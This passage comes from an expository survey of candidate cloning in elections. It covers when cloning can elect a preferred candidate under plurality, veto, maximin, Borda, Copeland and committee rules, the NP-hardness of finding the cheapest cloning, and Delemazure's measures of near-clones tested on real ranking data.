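For plurality with runoff, Elkind and colleagues use the same bound and clone every candidate, including c, until it is likely that no candidate has more than one first-place vote. In the 17-voter example, where eight voters rank c first and nine rank c last, this would probably leave 17 candidates tied with one first-place vote each. If officials drew the two finalists at random, there would be only a 21% chance that both were clones of c, and c would lose otherwise.

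The manager would do better to make many clones of the rivals but only two of c. If no rival's clone gets more than one first place, both clones of c reach the final outright unless c's supporters split 8–0 or 7–1, which has a probability of only 7%.

### Maximin with random orders

Under maximin, the manager needs a rival's clones to lose badly to one another. In the hardest case, c has a score of 1, so every clone of a stronger rival must lose to some other clone on all ballots or all but one. This almost never happened in random trials by Elkind and colleagues with five or seven voters and up to 50 clones, which they took as a sign that the probability of success is unlikely to approach 1 as the number of clones grows.

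For any Pareto undominated candidate, the probability that cloning succeeds approaches 1, but only with astronomical numbers of clones. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, study the same mathematical problem in database searching, without mentioning elections. In voting terms, call a clone a survivor if no other clone beats it on all the ballots or all but one. They prove that for any fixed number of voters, the expected number of survivors tends to zero as the number of clones grows. The probability that there are no survivors therefore approaches 1, and so does the probability that cloning succeeds.

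To see why, suppose there are five voters and N clones, and let x₁ to x₅ be one clone's positions on the five ballots, scaled from 0 at the top of the block to 1 at the bottom. Another clone beats it on the first four ballots with probability x₁x₂x₃x₄. For the clone to survive, this product and the four others like it must be no more than about 1/N, which typically requires each position to be within about N^(−1/4) of the top. The share of clones that high on all five ballots is proportional to N^(−5/4), so their expected number is proportional to N × N^(−5/4) = N^(−1/4), which tends to zero as N grows.

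The decline is extremely slow, however. Hwang and colleagues estimated the average number of survivors by simulation:

| Voters | 10,000 clones | 100,000 clones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4.82 | 3.61 |
| 6 | 23.98 | 24.38 |
| 7 | 83.89 | 111.79 |

With four voters and 100,000 clones, the chance of success is at least 1 − 0.29 = 71%. With seven voters, the average number of survivors is still rising at 100,000 clones. For a large number N of clones, the formula gives about 157/N^(1/4) survivors with five voters. This falls below one half at about ten billion clones, which ensures at least an even chance of success. With seven voters, reaching that point would take roughly 10²⁸ clones.

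### Veto

Under veto, every losing candidate can become a sure co-winner. Suppose L voters rank c last, and the manager replaces c with L + 1 clones. Each of these L voters puts exactly one clone last, and no other voter puts any clone last, so at least one clone has no last places. No candidate can do better than that, so this clone is a co-winner. This holds whatever order voters choose for the clones, even if every voter ranks c last.

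In Tideman's school election, 23 of the 36 voters rank Nicolaus last, so he needs 24 clones to guarantee that at least one has no last places. Nobody ranks Michelle last, so she shares the victory, and no cloning can change that. But if the school drew lots among the tied candidates, Nicolaus could reduce her chances by adding more clones. With 100 clones, at least 77 would have no last places, and one of them would win the draw at least 77 times out of 78.

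### Borda in the most favourable order

Suppose the manager adds t clones of c and every voter orders the clones alike. The top clone gains t points on every ballot, because all the added clones are below it. A rival a gains t points only from the voters who prefer a to c. If a is s points ahead and v voters prefer c to a, the top clone catches up with a once t × v ≥ s. When c is Pareto undominated, v is at least 1 for every rival, so the top clone catches up with all of them if t is large enough.

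If c is Pareto dominated, there is a candidate a whom every voter prefers to c. After any cloning, every ballot still ranks all clones of a above all clones of c, so every clone of a gets more points than any clone of c, and no clone of c can win. So under the most favourable order, cloning can elect c exactly when c is Pareto undominated.

Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters:

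| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, c, b, d |
| 1 | d, c, b, a |

Candidate a wins with 9 points, against 8 for c, 4 for b and 3 for d. One voter prefers c to a, and a is one point ahead, so adding one clone of c is enough to close the gap. If all four voters rank the two clones of c in the same order, the higher-ranked clone ties with a at 12 points. If even one voter disagrees with the others, neither clone gets more than 11, and a still wins.

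### Cloning a candidate just below c

Making more clones of c does not guarantee success in this election. With t added clones, a has 9 + 3t points. If two voters order the clones one way and the other two use the reverse order, each clone has 8 + 2t points, so a stays ahead however large t is.

Cloning b works much better. For each added clone of b, c gains a point on all four ballots, while a gains a point on only three. The order of the clones doesn't matter, because all of them are always below c. Candidates a and c always tie at 12 points when there are two clones of b. When there are three, c always has 16 points to a's 15.

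Candidate b is useful because every voter already ranks it directly below c, like a clone of c whose position is known. If such a candidate exists and c is Pareto undominated, adding enough clones of that candidate will always make c a winner.

Cloning may not guarantee that a candidate wins, even if the candidate can win when voters order the clones favourably. Suppose a and c are the only candidates, and two of three voters prefer a. The third prefers c, so c is Pareto undominated and can win under a favourable order. But if all voters rank the clones of a in the same order and spread their support evenly among the clones of c, then a or its top clone wins however the candidates are cloned.

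### Cloning only the preferred candidate

A party can often nominate several candidates but can't make other parties do the same. Elkind and colleagues therefore ask when cloning c alone guarantees success under Borda, and they find an exact answer for an even number of voters.

The manager does worst when, as in the four-voter example, half the voters rank the clones in one order and half in the reverse order. With n voters and t added clones, every clone then gains nt/2 points. No order can be worse, because the clones always gain nt/2 points on average, so the best clone gains at least that much. Each rival gains t points from every voter who prefers that rival to c.

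Write S(x) for the original Borda score of x and m(c, x) for the majority margin of c over x. Comparing the gains shows that success is certain exactly when, for every rival x,

t × m(c, x) ≥ 2 × (S(x) − S(c)).

This limits t in two ways:

- **Rivals who are ahead of c.** Each such rival a must lose to c head to head, and t must be at least 2(S(a) − S(c))/m(c, a).
- **Rivals who are not ahead but beat c head to head.** Each such rival b gains on c with every added clone, so t must be at most 2(S(c) − S(b))/m(b, c).

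A suitable t exists if the largest lower limit, rounded up to a whole number, is no greater than the smallest upper limit, rounded down. If some rival is ahead of c and does not lose to c, no number of clones is enough. If there are no rivals of the second kind, there is no upper limit.

The two limits can conflict. Suppose a is 3 points ahead of c but loses to c head-to-head by 2 votes, while b is 2 points behind c but beats c head-to-head by 2 votes. Then c needs at least three added clones to catch a, but with more than two, b could overtake every clone of c.

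A Condorcet winner has no such problem, because nobody beats it. Suppose six voters rank the candidates c, a, b and four rank them a, b, c. Candidate c beats both rivals but loses to a under Borda, 12 points to 14. The margin of c over a is 2, so t must be at least 2 × 2/2 = 2. With three clones of c in all, a has 22 points and at least one clone has 22 or more. Adding enough clones can always make a Condorcet winner who loses under Borda a sure co-winner.

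With an odd number of voters, the manager may need fewer clones. If the last electorate is halved, three voters rank the candidates c, a, b and two rank them a, b, c. Candidate a then leads c by 7 points to 6, and the formula again gives two added clones. But one is enough, because at least three of the five voters must prefer the same clone. That clone gets at least 6 + 3 = 9 points, which is enough to tie with a.

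In general, an odd number of voters loosens both limits slightly. The lower limit becomes (2(S(a) − S(c)) − 1)/m(c, a), and the upper limit (2(S(c) − S(b)) + 1)/m(b, c). Elkind and colleagues prove that cloning c alone can guarantee success only if a whole number t lies within these limits, but they could not show that having such a t is always enough.

It is enough, because Borda scores are whole numbers. If t is odd, the clones' average gain of nt/2 ends in a half, so the best clone must gain at least half a point more than the average. The looser limits allow for exactly this half point. If t is even, the average is a whole number and the extra half point is not guaranteed, but the looser limits allow no even t that the original limits exclude. The criterion is therefore exact for odd electorates too.

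### Borda with random orders

Elkind and colleagues observe that the worst orders for the manager give every clone about the same score, and that random orders are expected to do the same, so they warn that a manager who clones only c should prepare for the worst case. But the manager needs only one clone to win, and with many clones the best one may score far above the average.

In the four-voter election with t added clones of c, a clone catches up with a if the number of clones ranked above it, added up over the four voters, is less than t. If each voter orders the clones at random, the probability that some clone catches up is 12.5% with two clones of c in all, 18.5% with three, and about 23% with four. As the number of clones grows, each clone's chance approaches 1/24, the probability that four random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. With 100 clones, about four catch up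 with a on average.

For any Pareto undominated candidate, each clone's chance of success approaches some fixed positive number. The manager can make as many clones as needed, so the probability that at least one succeeds approaches 1.

But in a large electorate this number can be tiny, and then the warning is sound. If 450 of 1,000 voters prefer c to a leading rival, each clone of c has about a 1 in 50 million chance of catching that rival, so the manager would need tens of millions of clones.

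### Finding a guaranteed Borda victory is NP-hard

If the manager may clone only c, the limits on t give a fast test for whether cloning can guarantee that c wins. Elkind and colleagues called it a challenging open problem whether a fast test exists when the manager may clone any candidate. Neveling and Rothe settled this in 2020 by proving that it is NP-hard to decide whether any cloning makes c a Borda winner under every order, even if clones are free.

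Their proof, like the one for k-approval under every order, uses exact cover. Take 12 items and 12 triples, with each item in three of the triples. In the corresponding election, each item and each triple is a candidate, and there are a few others, including c and a strong rival, a. The ballots give the following starting positions:

- Candidate a is 8 points ahead of c.
- Each item is 2 points behind c.
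- Each triple is more than 6 points behind c.

Adding one clone of a triple brings c 2 points closer to a, but brings each of that triple's three items 2 points closer to c. The triple's clones gain at most 6 points on c, so they never catch up. If the manager clones any candidate other than a triple, voters can order the clones so that c loses.

The manager must therefore add at least four clones of triples to catch a. Each item can gain on c only once, because a second gain would put it ahead of c. Four triples contain 12 places, so they must include each of the 12 items exactly once.

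## Finding the cheapest cloning

A manager with a limited budget needs to know how few clones are enough. Elkind and colleagues prove an exact minimum for several rules. The numbers in the table include the original, so three clones means two added candidates. Except in the second veto row, the numbers apply when voters order the clones in the way that best suits the manager.

| Rule | Whom to clone | Fewest clones |
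|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each rival ahead of c | The rival's first places divided by c's, rounded up |
| Maximin | Each rival ahead of c | The number of voters divided by c's score, rounded up |
| Veto | c | 2 |
| Veto, every order | c | c's last places divided by one more than the winner's, rounded down, plus 1 |
| Borda, if all clones cost the same | c | For each rival ahead, its lead divided by the number of voters who prefer c to it, rounded up; take the largest result and add 1 |

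### Why fewer clones fail

Under plurality, only clones of a can take first places from a. If a has 8 first places and c has 3, two clones of a are too few, because one of them must get at least 4 votes, more than c has. The number of clones needed for each rival doesn't depend on the other rivals, so even if prices differ, the manager can add them up and compare the total with the budget. Finding the cheapest cloning that succeeds with a probability of, say, 90% is harder, and Elkind and colleagues left open whether a fast method exists.

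Suppose that under maximin there are n voters and c has score s. A rival a who is ahead of c gets more than s votes against every outsider, so to keep every clone of a from finishing ahead of c, each clone must lose to another clone with at most s votes. If we move repeatedly from a clone to one that beats it by such a margin, some clone eventually repeats, which gives a cycle of victories. For each victory, at most s ballots rank the loser above the winner. But every ballot must do this for at least one victory in the cycle, because no ranking can agree with a whole cycle. A cycle of r clones therefore needs r × s ≥ n, so there must be at least n/s clones.

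At least three clones are always needed. Suppose a is ahead of c. If c's score were half the votes or more, a would beat c head to head, and c could not have had that score. So c's score is less than half the votes, and the number of votes divided by it rounds up to at least 3. In Tideman's 27-voter profile, z gets 12 votes against each clone, and 27/12 rounds up to 3, so his counterexample uses as few clones as possible.

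For veto, suppose 51 of 100 voters rank b last, 40 rank c last and 9 rank a last, so a wins. Adding one clone of c is enough if all voters order the two clones alike, because nobody then ranks the upper one last. To succeed however voters order the clones, the manager needs 40/10 + 1 = 5 clones, counting c itself. All five could lose to a only if each had at least 10 last places, which would take 50, and c has only 40. With four clones, each could get exactly 10, and a would still win.

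Under Borda, adding one clone of any candidate narrows a's lead over c by at most one point for each voter who prefers c to a. If all voters rank the clones in the same order, adding a clone of c achieves this maximum against every rival at once, so cloning anyone else can't be cheaper when all clones have the same price. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, c, b, d and one ranks them d, c, b, a. Candidate c needs one added clone to catch a, and d needs six. No number of clones can make b win, even though b has more points than d, because every voter prefers c to b. Chevaleyre and colleagues get the same numbers for new candidates whom voters may rank anywhere.

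### Two ways to win a runoff

Plurality with runoff has no single formula, because c can either face a rival in the final or fill both places with its own clones. Xia, Lang and Monnot (2011), in *Possible Winners When New Alternatives Join*, give an example with 18 voters that allows both:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c, d |
| 3 | b, a, c, d |
| 7 | d, a, c, b |
| 2 | d, c, b, a |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |

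Candidate d has 9 first places, a has 4, b has 3 and c has 2. Head to head, c beats b 11 to 7, ties with d and loses to a. The manager can work out the cost of each final that c would not lose and pick the cheapest. For each final, the cloning must leave no other candidate with more first places than either finalist.

| Final | Most first places anyone else may have | Clones required | Added candidates |
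|---|---|---|---|
| Two clones of c | 1 | 2 of c, 4 of a, 3 of b, 9 of d | 14 |
| c and b | 2 | 2 of a, 5 of d | 5 |
| c and d | 2 | 2 of a, 2 of b | 2 |

The cheapest plan adds two candidates but relies most on ties. Candidate c has to win a four-way tie for second place and then ties with d in the final. The plan that adds five candidates also leaves c tied for second place, but c then beats b outright. If nobody can clone b, the five-candidate plan is the only one of the three that remains possible.

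If c loses to every rival, as in the earlier 17-voter example, it can win only by filling both places in the final with its own clones.

### Borda when prices differ

If c is too expensive to clone, the Borda formula doesn't help, and the manager must look for other candidates whose clones would help c against the right rivals. Elkind and colleagues prove that finding them is NP-hard, again using exact cover, the problem of choosing triples that together contain every item exactly once.

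Suppose there are 12 items, so an exact cover consists of four triples. In the corresponding election, each item and each triple is a candidate. The items are the rivals c has to catch, and they lead c by 1 to 12 points. The triples are the candidates the manager can clone.

For each triple, one ballot ranks c above the triple and the triple above its three items. Every other ballot ranks the triple below c and all the items. Each added clone of the triple therefore gives c and the nine items outside the triple a point on every ballot, but the triple's own three items miss a point on the one ballot that ranks them below it. So c gains one point relative to those three items and none relative to the other nine. With 12 added clones of the triple, c catches up with all three, whatever their lead.

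The first added clone of a triple costs 1, and further clones of it are free. The manager can't clone anyone else and has a budget of 4, which is enough to clone four triples. For c to catch every item, each item must belong to at least one cloned triple. Since there are 12 items and each triple contains three, the four triples must contain each item exactly once. Conversely, cloning the triples in any exact cover succeeds at a price of 4.

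The clones of a triple always stay together below c, so their order makes no difference. The problem is therefore NP-hard whether the manager wants to succeed in one order, in every order or with any given probability. The prices are also plausible. Elkind and colleagues suggest that a first clone may require research into the candidate's platform, after which more copies cost nothing.

### Copeland with equal prices

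Under Copeland, finding the cheapest cloning is NP-hard even if every added clone costs the same. The example again has 12 items, but now with eight triples and a budget of four added clones. The candidates are c, the items, the triples, two leaders and some others included only to adjust the scores.

Candidate c beats every triple, while both leaders tie with every triple. Each item beats the triples that do not contain it and ties with those that do. Adding one clone of a triple therefore gives one point to c and to each of the nine items outside the triple, but none to the items in the triple or to the leaders.

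| Candidate | Original score | After adding one clone of each triple in an exact cover |
|---|---|---|
| c | 20 | 24 |
| Each item | 21 | 24 |
| Each leader | 24 | 24 |

Candidate c is 4 points behind the leaders and gains at most one point from each added clone, so all four of the manager's clones must bring c closer to both leaders. Cloning an item, a leader or one of the further candidates doesn't do this, which leaves clones of triples and of c itself. If none of the four clones covers some item, that item gains a point from each clone and finishes with 25, ahead of c. A clone of c covers no items, because every item beats c. So the manager has to choose four triples that cover all 12 items.

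Elkind and colleagues' proof of this hardness covers only elections with an even number of voters, although they say the result extends to odd numbers. Their construction contains tied contests, which cannot occur when an odd number of voters submit complete rankings.

### Clones, known spoilers and unknown newcomers

Elkind and colleagues compare cloning with two related problems, adding candidates from a known pool and finding possible co-winners when unknown newcomers join. The next table shortens their comparison and includes one entry from later work. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means NP-hard. Every added candidate costs the same.

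| Rule | Known pool | Unknown newcomers | Clones, most favourable order | Clones, every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Hard | Easy | Easy | Impossible |
| Plurality with runoff | Hard | Easy | Easy | Impossible |
| Veto | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Maximin | Hard | Hard | Easy | Impossible |
| Borda | Hard | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| 2-approval | Hard | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| k-approval, k at least 3 | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
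| Copeland | Hard | Open | Hard | Hard |

The original table had two gaps, Borda in every order and Copeland with newcomers. Neveling and Rothe proved that the first is hard. Xia and colleagues proved that the second is NP-complete, even with one newcomer, for a version of Copeland that counts only wins. Their theorem does not cover the version in *Cloning in Elections*, where a tie is worth half a win. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) lists the result under just "Copeland", which makes it look more general than it is.

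Under 2-approval, the manipulation problem is easy with newcomers but hard with clones. A newcomer can take a different place on each ballot, so it can take approvals from different rivals on different ballots without reducing c's. A clone of a takes the approval of whoever is second on every ballot that ranks a first, including those where c is second.

Chevaleyre and colleagues give an exact test for one newcomer under k-approval. Candidate c is a possible co-winner if and only if two conditions hold:

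- Each rival ahead of c is in the last approved place on at least as many ballots as its lead over c.
- The leads of these rivals add up to no more than c's own approvals.

The difference shows up in the elections that Elkind and colleagues built from networks. When four points form a chain, each point has 64 approvals to c's 63, and no cloning can elect c, but adding a single newcomer can. The newcomer goes to the top of four ballots that each had a different point in second place, so every point drops to 63. With an unlimited supply of newcomers, any candidate whom at least one voter approves can become a co-winner.

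The reverse is true for maximin. A clone of a lowers only the scores of a and its clones, so the manager can deal with the rivals one at a time. A single newcomer can lower the scores of many rivals at once, but it must not beat c. Xia and colleagues use this conflict to encode an exact cover problem. In their election, the newcomer must rank above each item often enough to lower that item's score, and below c on enough ballots to keep its own score low. Each triple has a ballot that ranks only its three items below c. If the newcomer is below c on that ballot, it can rank above only those three items. The ballots that keep it below c must therefore belong to triples that cover all the items.

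Every problem in the first column of the table is hard because a proof can use a known pool of spoilers with any positions in the voters' rankings. For plurality with runoff, Elkind and colleagues use an election in which u has 19 first places, w has 18 and c has 7. Each spoiler has a triple of items drawn from a set of 12. For each item, one of u's supporters and one of w's would rank any spoiler whose triple contains it above everyone else. If the manager can add only four spoilers, c wins alone only when they take all 24 of these votes, which again requires an exact cover. These results require c to be the sole winner, whereas the cloning results accept a tie.

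Elkind and colleagues use an artificial voting rule to show that adding known spoilers can be easier than cloning, though it might seem otherwise from the table. Under this rule, the ballots encode a puzzle and a proposed solution, both written in zeros and ones. The order of the top two candidates on each ballot gives one digit of the solution, and the order of the candidates below them gives one digit of the puzzle. If the solution is correct, every candidate wins. Otherwise, the candidate ranked last by the last voter wins.

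If the manager splits the top candidate into two clones, the voters' rankings of the clones can encode any solution to the puzzle, so deciding whether such a cloning can succeed is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. Known spoilers have fixed positions on the ballots, so they can encode only what is already there. Four added spoilers can encode any puzzle and solution that a larger group could, so the manager can quickly check every group of up to four.

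### What NP-hardness does not prevent

NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, so a manager with few candidates and a small budget may still be able to try every option.

The hardness results also concern finding the exact minimum cost, and a manager may accept paying more. In the Borda elections built from triples, the manager can repeatedly pay for the triple that contains the most items not yet covered. By a standard result on covering problems, this costs at most 11/6 times the minimum. Elkind and colleagues suggest approximation algorithms for computationally hard cloning problems as a topic for further research.

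Under Copeland with an odd number of voters, a manager who can add many clones can use the general construction for free clones. With six candidates, of whom c beats two, the manager replaces c with 13 clones and each of those two with 25, which adds 60 candidates. It is easy to find a number of clones that works this way, though finding the smallest may be difficult.

Some problems are hard only when the electorate is large. Neveling and Rothe find algorithms whose running time may grow very fast with the number of voters but only polynomially with everything else. The algorithms apply to a committee rule that becomes ordinary k-approval when there is one seat. For any fixed k of at least 2, they find the cheapest cloning, both for the most favourable order and for every order. NP-hardness therefore gives little protection to a small group of voters using 2-approval.

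k-approval is also manageable when there are few candidates and the cloning has to work however voters order the clones. Making more than k clones of any candidate is then pointless, because all voters might rank the extra ones below the other k, where they are never approved. With ten candidates and 2-approval, each candidate has one or two clones, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clonings to consider.

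Borda is more resistant in this respect. Neveling and Rothe show that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of voters when prices differ, which is strong evidence that no method of this kind exists. The proof needs only two different prices, and it holds whether the cloning must succeed for at least one order of the clones or for every order.

Computational difficulty can also be a nuisance. Xia and colleagues point out that organisers who want to tell applicants early that they can no longer win need a rule that makes possible co-winners easy to find. The same organisers might prefer a rule that makes this hard if they worry that the chair will add candidates to influence the result.

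### Committees

In committee elections, Neveling and Rothe count a cloning as successful if the preferred candidate c or one of its clones belongs to at least one winning committee.

| Rule | Most favourable order | Every order |
|---|---|---|
| Single nontransferable vote: most first places | Easy, whatever the prices | Impossible |
| k-Borda: most Borda points | Easy if all clones cost the same, hard if prices differ | Hard, even if clones are free |
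| Bloc: most approvals, with one per seat | Hard, even if clones are free | Hard, even if clones are free |
| Single transferable vote | Hard, even if clones are free | Hard, even if clones are free |

The cheapest cloning is easy to find under single nontransferable vote because the rule works like plurality. If there are three seats, two rivals may stay ahead of c. The manager calculates the cost of bringing each stronger rival down to c's level, leaves the two most expensive alone and clones the rest.

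An example with 15 voters shows how single transferable vote loses its independence of clones when there are two seats:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | d, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, d |
| 4 | c, b, d |

The quota is 15/3 + 1 = 6. Candidate d takes the first seat with 8 votes, and the 2 surplus ballots pass to b, who then has 5 votes to c's 4. So c drops out and b gets the other seat.

If the manager splits d into two clones with 4 votes each, neither reaches the quota and there is no surplus. Candidate b now has the fewest votes, 3, and drops out. b's ballots go to c, who reaches 7 and wins a seat, and one of d's clones takes the other seat. The clones delay d's election until it is too late for the surplus to save b, so they change the order in which outsiders drop out, which clones can't do when there is only one seat.

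Neveling and Rothe also consider the Chamberlin–Courant rules, under which each voter judges a committee only by the member that voter ranks highest. Cloning is NP-hard under these rules because finding the winning committee is already NP-hard without clones, which makes the hardness less reassuring.

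## Candidates that are nearly clones

In 1934 the Democrat Charles Martin won the race for governor of Oregon with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican who ran as an independent, received 95,519, and the official Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, received 86,923. Berker and colleagues use this race to introduce the problem of similar candidates, since the two Republicans together received 61% of the votes cast for these three candidates.

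If Zimmerman and Dunne were clones, either would have beaten Martin by 182,442 votes to 116,677 in a two-way race. Nobody can test whether they were clones, because the ballots recorded only first choices. But it would require that none of those 182,442 voters ranked Martin second, which is hard to believe. *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation* (Herzig 1963) describes Zimmerman as a progressive who had fought the private power companies and was endorsed by the State Federation of Labor. Martin had entered Congress as an advocate of public power and campaigned for governor as a New Deal supporter, so some of Zimmerman's voters probably preferred Martin to Dunne.

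The two Republicans may still have kept each other from winning. Without Zimmerman in the race, Dunne would have needed about 66% of Zimmerman's voters to beat Martin, and without Dunne, Zimmerman would have needed about 62% of Dunne's. Tideman's criterion does not cover this case, because the Republicans are not clones if even one voter ranks Martin between them.

### Two measures of closeness

Delemazure proposes two ways to measure how far a pair of candidates is from being clones:

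- **α** is the smallest share of voters one would have to remove to make the two candidates clones. This is the share who rank somebody between them.
- **β** is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to bring the two together on every ballot, divided by the number of voters. This is the average number of candidates between them.

If one in five of the Republicans' voters in Oregon had ranked Martin second, α would have been 0.12. So would β, because in a race with three candidates, at most one can come between the other two. With more candidates the measures can disagree sharply, as in Delemazure's example with ten voters and 100 candidates:

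| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a₂, a₁, a₃, then the rest |
| 4 | a₁, a₂, a₃, then the rest |
| 1 | a₁, a₃, then the rest, with a₂ last |

Only one voter separates a₁ from a₂, with 98 candidates between them, so α is 0.1 and β is 9.8. Four voters separate a₁ from a₃, each by a single candidate, so α and β are both 0.4. Therefore a₁ is closer to a₂ than to a₃ by α, but much closer to a₃ by β.

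Whether α or β is low depends on the number of candidates, m. Each ballot ranks m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs next to each other, a share of 2/m. The average α over all pairs is therefore 1 − 2/m in every profile, and a similar count gives an average β of (m − 2)/3. An α of 0.4 is unremarkable with four candidates, where the average is 0.5, but low with ten, where it is 0.8.

### No threshold is small enough

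One could extend Tideman's criterion by applying his two conditions to every pair whose α is below some small threshold. Delemazure proves that no rule can satisfy this if it follows the majority when only two candidates stand. The proof needs just three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Candidates b and c are perfect clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so their α is 1/(2k + 1), which falls below any threshold if k is large enough. Somebody has to win, but every possibility leads to a contradiction:

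- If a wins, b should win after a leaves. But c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
- If b wins, c should win after b leaves. But a beats c by k + 1 votes to k.
- If c wins, b should win after c leaves. But a beats b by k + 1 votes to k.

With three candidates α and β are equal, so the proof also covers β.

The second and third cases involve only the perfect clones, so any rule that meets Tideman's original criterion must elect a, who is also the Condorcet winner. The contradiction comes from then treating b as a's replacement, even though one voter ranks a first and b last.

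Every head-to-head contest in this profile is decided by one vote. The example needs close contests because near-clones have similar margins against any outsider. Each voter who ranks an outsider between two candidates shifts the difference between their margins against that outsider by 2. If a share α of n voters separates the pair, the margins therefore differ by at most 2αn. With 10,000 voters and an α of 1%, that is 200 votes, so if one of the pair beats an outsider by more than 200, the other beats that outsider too. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every profile, but it does not show that near-clones often cause trouble.

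### Letting one of the two leave

Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two candidates can leave without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. The profile above meets this requirement because a still wins after b leaves.

The weaker version forbids mutual spoiling, in which each candidate would win without the other but both lose when they run together. It still allows one candidate to spoil the other's chances. Suppose that 70% of Zimmerman's voters preferred Dunne to Martin, but only 60% of Dunne's preferred Zimmerman to Martin. Under instant runoff (the alternative vote), Dunne would be eliminated first and Martin would beat Zimmerman. Without Zimmerman, Dunne would beat Martin. The weaker version permits this because Martin would still win if Dunne had not run.

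With four or more candidates, however, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all fail even the weaker version, however small α or β is. Here is Delemazure's profile for instant runoff, with 405 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters, about 1% of the total, separate a from b. Candidate d has the fewest first places, 100, and drops out, and those ballots pass to a. Candidate c drops out next, and c's 101 ballots also pass to a. Candidate a then beats b by 303 to 102.

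If b does not run, a starts with 202 first places, d with 102 and c with 101. Now c is eliminated before d, and c's ballots go to d, who beats a by 203 to 202. If a does not run instead, d beats b by the same score. So a wins when a and b both run, but neither can win without the other. Enlarging the first four groups makes α as small as desired.

For ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, the counterexample uses a cycle in which a beats b by a huge margin, b beats c by 12 and c beats a by 8. Candidate a also beats d by 4, d beats b by 2, and c and d tie. Both rules elect a, because b's victory over c is larger than c's victory over a. If b is removed, c wins, and if a is removed, d wins. Only 13 voters rank another candidate between a and b, no matter how many other voters there are.

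Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule satisfies even the weaker version with four or more candidates. He suggests studying rules that choose by lottery and requiring only that a near-clone's exit change the probabilities by a small amount that depends on α. Random dictatorship meets this requirement because, if x leaves, an outsider can gain only when the voter drawn ranks x first and somebody other than y second. All such voters separate x from y, so the outsiders' combined probability rises by at most α.

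### Where the weaker version holds

The results are better with three candidates, provided the rule produces a single winner. Instant runoff then satisfies the weaker version if and only if α is at most one third. To see why, let a and b be the close pair and c the other candidate. If instant runoff eliminates a or b first, removing that candidate at the start would not have changed the winner.

Suppose instead that c drops out first. Then at most a third of voters rank c first, and at most another third rank c between a and b. At least half of this second group prefer one member of the pair, say a, to c. If b leaves, the voters who prefer c to a make up at most 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the electorate. They can reach exactly half only in a profile with several winners, which the theorem excludes, so a wins.

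Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which coincide when there are three candidates, satisfy the weaker version for any α. If there is no cycle, a losing member of the pair can leave safely. In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, b can leave safely if c wins, and a can leave safely if a or b wins. This argument doesn't use the closeness of a and b, so we learn little about clones from it.

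The same reasoning extends to larger elections if no head-to-head contest is tied and the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, has at most three members. The weaker version then holds for any rule that elects someone from the Smith set and ignores everyone outside it, as ranked pairs and Schulze's rule do. Delemazure cites evidence that most elections with many voters have a Condorcet winner, and that the others usually have a Smith set of at most three. The 13-voter counterexample needs a larger cycle, so failures like it should be rare in practice. The stricter version, however, can fail even when there is a Condorcet winner, as the three-candidate profile shows.

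### How close real candidates are

Delemazure looked for clones in three collections of real rankings:

| | Scottish local elections | Figure skating | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,070 | 48 | 2,581 |
| Voters in each | 43 to 2,905 | 7 to 9 | 5 |
| Candidates in each | 3 to 14 | 14 to 30 | 4 |
| Profiles with perfect clones | None | 22 (46%) | 943 (37%) |

The Scottish elections fill several seats at once by single transferable vote, so parties often nominate more than one candidate, but no election had a pair of perfect clones. The closest pair in each election had an average α of 0.24 and an average β of 0.44. When at most a fifth of voters separated two candidates, the two belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time. For candidates from different parties, the closest pair in each election had an average α of 0.45 and an average β of 0.9.

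Scottish voters may rank as few candidates as they like, but these figures cover only the ballots that ranked everyone. The elections originally had between 664 and 14,217 voters each, so Delemazure discarded most of the ballots in many of them. A voter who ranked only a party's two candidates would have kept them together, but he excluded such ballots. The true α for party colleagues could therefore be lower, although the missing ballots might also include many that rank only one of the two.

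The skating contests produced many perfect clones because they had few judges, who largely agreed. For the closest pair in each contest, α averaged 0.09 and β averaged 0.135. Agreement can also make α misleading. If every judge gives the same ranking, the skaters in first and third place have an α of 1, the highest possible, although only one skater separates them. Delemazure considers β much more informative for this data.

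In the deliberation experiments, groups of five participants ranked four statements on topics such as climate change. A language model had written the statements from the participants' opinions, so the statements were often similar. With so few voters and candidates, some clones would appear by chance. When Delemazure generated random rankings for five voters and four candidates, 17% of the profiles contained perfect clones. The share in the experiments was about twice that, partly because participants often agreed on the whole ranking.

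### How four rules handle close pairs

For each pair that at least one voter but no more than a fifth of voters separated, Delemazure checked whether removing either candidate would violate the extended criterion. The table gives the share of pairs that passed, with the share that passed the weaker version in brackets. (The caption in the paper describes these as the shares that "break" the criterion, but it must mean the opposite, because instant runoff and ranked pairs score 100% on perfect clones.)

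| Rule | Scottish elections | Figure skating | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 85% (96%) |
| Ranked pairs | 94% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 83% (96%) |
| Borda | 84% (92%) | 100% (100%) | 71% (93%) |
| Plurality | 84% (87%) | 100% (100%) | 73% (92%) |

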